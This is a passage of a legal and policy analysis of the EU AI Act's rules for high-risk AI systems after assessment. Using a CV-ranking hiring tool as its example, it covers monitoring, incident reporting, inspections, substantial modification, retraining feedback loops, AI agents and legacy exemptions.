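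EU law gives researchers special access to data from very large online platforms, but the AI Act creates no similar right for hiring tools. If it did, the rules would have to stop people from posing as researchers to learn how to get a CV to the top of the ranking. A dishonest provider might also recognise the researchers' account and score their CVs higher, so researchers should sometimes test through an employer's account.

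An accredited in-house assessor would be a smaller step. Jacobs and colleagues note that some of the EU's standard assessment procedures for products let a manufacturer use one. The national accreditation body would check the team's competence, and the team would have to be separate from the people who design the product. This would improve on Annex VI, which lets a tool's own developers assess it. The improvement may be limited, since Boeing's authorised employees also had a special status and still felt pressure from their employer. In-house assessors would need a duty to report serious concerns to the authority, and protection from dismissal if they did.

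Of these remedies, random re-checks could probably start soonest. Authorities can already request the technical documentation and obtain the data, so they mainly need staff and a budget. The results would also help the Commission, which must consider how well internal control has worked before it can require notified bodies to assess hiring tools. If authorities only follow up complaints, the Commission will make that decision with little idea of how many assessments are sound.

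## Changes to the system after the assessment

Even a sound assessment covers only one version of a system, used in the conditions its provider expected. The company trained version 3.2 of the CV-ranking tool on applications that German and Dutch employers received between 2022 and 2025. By 2029 the company may have retrained the tool several times, employers may be using it for other decisions, and applicants may be writing their CVs differently.

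A system's performance can also get worse without anyone changing the system. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. When an outbreak of respiratory disease mainly affects older people, the patients no longer resemble those in the developers' data. The original test results are still accurate, but they are a poor guide to how well the software sorts the new patients.

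### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to check whether the system still meets the requirements. The provider follows a written monitoring plan, and the Commission is due to issue guidance on the plan by September 2027.

Other organisations hold most of the useful data. The company behind the CV-ranking tool does not normally see whom an employer invites or hires. Deployers must monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant, but the Act does not clearly entitle the provider to their hiring records, so the company should secure access in its contracts. Deployers are also only required to keep the tool's logs for six months, and it can take longer than that to find out whether a new employee performs well.

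The provider also chooses what to monitor. If the plan tracks only how often recruiters agree with the ranking, the company may miss a growing gap between younger and older applicants.

### Reports of serious incidents

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore be reportable.

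According to the law firm Jones Walker (2025), a provider has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several member states, ten days to report a death, and fifteen days to report most other incidents. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, but it is unclear whether the Commission has issued a final version.

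These reporting rules suit sudden accidents better than discrimination. A falling lift is obvious, but a hiring tool that ranks disabled applicants too low produces no visible event, and the reporting deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Reporting it also means telling an authority that the tool may have broken discrimination law, which gives the provider a reason not to examine the tool too closely.

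The duty to report formally started in August 2026, because the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules covered only three sections of Chapter III. But one of those sections defines high-risk systems, so the duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027.

### Inspections and orders

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that national market surveillance authorities can use some of their powers remotely and run joint investigations with other countries, as well as request documents and source code. EU market surveillance law also allows them to obtain samples under a false identity, so an inspector could subscribe to the CV-ranking tool as an ordinary employer and test the version that customers use. If the tool fails, the authority can order the company to correct it or take it off the market, normally within 15 working days at most.

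The AI Office has similar powers over the systems it supervises and receives incident reports from their providers. According to the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. A company that refuses to cooperate faces penalty payments for each day of delay. If a national authority suspects one of these providers of a breach, it can ask the Office to assess the case, and the Office must reply within four months.

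Frequent updates make inspections harder. An applicant may complain about a rejection by version 3.2 when the company already runs version 5.1. The ten-year duty to keep documents does not clearly extend to old versions of the software, so the inspector may have no copy of version 3.2 to test. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but this helps only if the order arrives before the company has deleted them.

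### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) sets two conditions, and a change must meet both:

- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which somebody assessed it.

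Recital 128 is broader. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance. A new operating system that proved harmless would need a new assessment under the recital but not under the article, which is binding. In practice, the company can learn whether a change is harmless only by repeating many of its tests, which is much of the work of a new assessment.

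According to Nannini and colleagues, the Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, treats a product as new after an unplanned software update only if the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The AI Act refers to compliance being "affected", without specifying whether it has to get worse. A provider that makes its tool fairer would have a good argument that it needs no new assessment, but that argument might not succeed.

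Under internal control, the provider makes this decision alone. Punzi and colleagues propose that the provider define in advance which changes are relevant and which are minor, then record the date, the person responsible and the justification for each change. An authority could use this record to check whether the provider had applied its own definition consistently.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can decide strategically how broad to make the first assessment, because a broad one leaves fewer later changes to reassess. The paper comes from a think tank project that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from clear and narrow rules on modification. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject when the paper appeared in June.

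### Retraining the tool every year

The company can retrain the CV-ranking tool every January on the previous year's applications without a new assessment, as long as it planned this and described it in the technical documentation. It is unclear how precise the plan must be. A sentence such as "the model may be retrained from time to time" arguably covers the January retraining, but it would also cover almost any other change to the model.

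A better plan would name the source of the data, the tests and the results a new version must achieve. It could require, for example, that the tool and recruiter together miss no more than 25% of the invited applicants with long career breaks. A version that met this limit could then be released without a new assessment, but a version that exceeded it would fall outside the plan. The plan should also address new data sources, relabelled data and shifts in performance for particular groups, which *Update Opacity* (2026) lists among the changes that can require a new assessment.

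The plan's limits should apply to the total change since the version the company originally assessed. Suppose the tool shortlists 78% of invited applicants, and the plan allows that share to fall by up to two percentage points from one version to the next. After five retrainings, it could be down to 68% without any single change exceeding the limit.

The United States has a comparable arrangement for medical devices. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then retrain the device without a new application if it follows the plan and the result meets criteria set in advance. The paper suggests that an acceptance criterion could limit the probability of failure instead of using one average accuracy figure. An advantage of the American plan is that a regulator has approved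 it, whereas under internal control the provider writes the plan and decides whether it has kept to it.

### A new language model beneath the tool

Suppose the CV-ranking tool runs on another company's language model, and the supplier replaces that model with a newer one. The tool looks the same to recruiters and its provider has not changed its code, but the tool may now rank people quite differently.

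A provider that replaces its system's model probably needs a new assessment unless it planned for the replacement. Schnurr, discussing a similar case, also says the answer depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment. It is unclear whether a provider can plan for a model that does not exist yet. It could commit to accepting any successor that passes a fixed set of tests, including the paired CVs from its bias review. That would be a reasonable safeguard, but an authority might object that the tests were designed around the old model's weaknesses and could miss new ones.

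It is also slightly unclear who made the change. Read literally, Article 25 could make a supplier the provider of every hiring tool built on its new model, if the new model amounts to a substantial modification. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, so the tool's provider should assume that the duty is its own. Its written agreement with the supplier should guarantee early notice of a new model and continued access to the old one while the provider runs its tests.

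A planned change to one system can make another less reliable. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second program, from a different vendor, sets off an alarm when a patient's condition deteriorates, and it is less sensitive for patients whom the first program rated as low-risk. The first vendor updates its program as planned, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Its ratings now mean something slightly different, so the second program's alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed that program and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

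### Using the tool for promotions

Schnurr also describes a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to decide on promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider and have to carry out its own assessment, using whatever information about the tool's limitations the original provider has to hand over.

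The answer is less clear if an employer leaves the CV-ranking tool as it is and uploads its own employees' CVs to help decide whom to promote. The purpose is new, but the definition requires "a change to an AI system", and the employer has not changed the system. An authority could treat this as a modification of the intended purpose, which would require a new assessment, or as use contrary to the instructions, which the Act forbids but which does not lead to an assessment. On the second reading, nobody would test how well the tool ranks candidates for promotion. The company that provides the tool can reduce the problem by including promotions in the intended purpose from the start, or by explicitly ruling them out and blocking them in the software where it can.

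Employers can also change a tool's effects through its settings. Schnurr mentions a human resources department that uses the vendor's interface to adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. Another department extends the tool from entry-level jobs to every vacancy. It is unclear whether either change is substantial. A careful provider would test the whole range of settings it offers and lock any it has not tested.

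### How feedback loops make bias worse

Even retraining that follows the plan can go wrong if the tool learns from decisions it influenced. Suppose groups A and B each have 300 suitable applicants a year. The first version shortlists 240 of them from group A and 180 from group B. Recruiters invite every suitable person on the shortlist and never see the others, whom the records list as "not invited". The next version learns from these records and makes similar mistakes again:

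| Version | Suitable people found in A | Suitable people found in B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 240 of 300 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| After one retraining | 192 of 300 (64%) | 108 of 300 (36%) | 0.56 |
| After two retrainings | 154 of 300 (51%) | 65 of 300 (22%) | 0.42 |

The example assumes that each version finds 80% of the successful people from group A in its training records, and 60% of those from group B. If the new version copied the old one's decisions, the ratio would stay at 0.75. A real system could fall anywhere between these cases or outside them. In the example, a company might not notice that the tool is overlooking more and more good applicants, because testing each version against that version's training records gives 80% and 60% every time, so the gap appears stable.

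If a CV-screening tool is retrained on hiring decisions that its own scores influenced, it can reinforce its earlier mistakes. To prevent this, the company can have recruiters read a random sample of CVs each year without seeing the scores. This takes recruiters' time, but it lets the company estimate how many suitable people the tool misses and provides training data that the tool has not influenced.

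The duty in Article 15 to reduce feedback loops applies to systems that "continue to learn" after sale. It is unclear whether this covers a tool that its provider retrains once a year and releases as a new version, but the general duties on bias and risk apply to such a tool either way. Article 4a also cites cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs as a particular reason to let employers and others process sensitive data for bias checks.

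### When a changed system is still the same system

Ferrario compares these decisions with an old philosophical puzzle about a ship whose owners gradually replace every plank. The philosophers Carrara and Vermaas argue that what makes an artefact the same over time is its function and the norms for its proper working, rather than its parts. Ferrario adapts this idea to AI and asks whether three things have stayed the same:

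- the function the system performs
- its "trustworthiness profile", meaning the documented requirements for working properly, such as accuracy and fairness
- its "trustworthiness level", a combined measure of how well it meets those requirements

In the emergency example, the provider retrains the software overnight for about a month in response to the outbreak, and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, so the provider insists that it is the same system, but many clinicians want a new assessment. Ferrario agrees with the clinicians unless the provider had planned the changes, because the new constraints and explanations alter the system's profile, and stable accuracy alone is not enough to show that a system is the same.

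Ferrario proposes dividing the combined measure into a few bands, so that a fall into a lower band would be a reason to consider a new assessment but small fluctuations would not. This rule would be harder to evade than a vague definition. It has a serious drawback for a hiring tool, because better overall accuracy could hide worse treatment of one group. Separate limits for each group would be safer. The provider would also choose the weights in the combined measure, although Ferrario wants the provider to disclose and justify them. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it in practice.

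The Act does not say when two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. If an authority finds that the CV-ranking tool discriminates, and a reseller offers the tool under another name with a different interface, the Act has no test for whether the finding and the order to correct the fault extend to the second product. Ferrario would compare the three elements, which would at least give the authority and the reseller specific points to dispute.

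### AI agents whose behaviour changes in use

An AI agent plans its own steps and uses other software to carry them out. A recruitment agent might screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews in a calendar and draft the rejections. Its behaviour can change without an update, for instance because it remembers earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example for a recruitment agent | Substantial modification? |
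|---|---|---|
| Behaviour the provider anticipated, tested and documented | It chooses between two approved calendar programs | No |
| The model itself, through learning in use | It adjusts its ranking after each hiring decision | Possibly, if the first assessment did not cover this |
| Behaviour nobody anticipated | It remembers that a recruiter rejected three older applicants, and starts to rank similar people lower | Hard to determine |

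The case in the last row is the most troublesome. The provider has released nothing new and the model is the same, so there is no obvious moment to ask whether a modification has taken place. EU product law assumes that products change through separate events such as updates, and Nannini and colleagues regard this mismatch as the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

One recommendation is to save the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals, compare its behaviour with that recorded in the original assessment, and set limits beyond which the provider must review the agent. Agents do not always act in the same way, so without the saved copies the provider cannot tell whether an odd ranking is ordinary variation or the result of something the agent has picked up.

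The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose changes in behaviour nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements, and so cannot legally go on sale in the EU. This is a strict reading, but it follows fairly naturally from the duties on logging, oversight and monitoring. The paper appeared in April 2026, before the postponement, and for recruitment agents its conclusion now matters from December 2027. The paper also acknowledges that validated methods for evaluating agents hardly exist yet, so even a conscientious provider may struggle to prove that its agent has stayed within limits.

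A general-purpose agent, such as an office assistant with access to a company's files, might start comparing job candidates even though the company didn't buy it for that purpose. Schnurr considers the Article 25 rule on new high-risk purposes poorly suited to an agent whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because there is no initial assessment to compare against and the new use may not have been anyone's decision.

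### Systems on the market before December 2027

A system with a listed use that is already on sale when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 at the latest. The exemption covers other duties besides the conformity assessment, so the provider of an older CV-ranking tool also needs no monitoring plan or database entry and does not have to report serious incidents. Private employers that use the tool are also exempt from their own duties under the high-risk regime.

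The law does not define a "significant change in design". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, equates it with a substantial modification, but the law uses different terms for the two. The difference could matter for tools that are retrained yearly. An older tool has had no initial assessment, so the usual exemption for changes planned in that assessment does not fit. But its provider could argue that new data leave the design unchanged, and so keep retraining the tool indefinitely without an assessment. It would be much harder to argue that replacing the language model leaves the design unchanged.

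No public register will show how many such tools are in use. The legislators postponed the starting date, which gave providers 16 more months to put systems on the market under the exemption. The rule also discourages improvement, because a company that discovers bias in an older tool may need to redesign it, and a thorough redesign could end its exemption from the full requirements. Discrimination law still applies to the old version, so the company has some reason to fix it if somebody outside the company can prove the bias.
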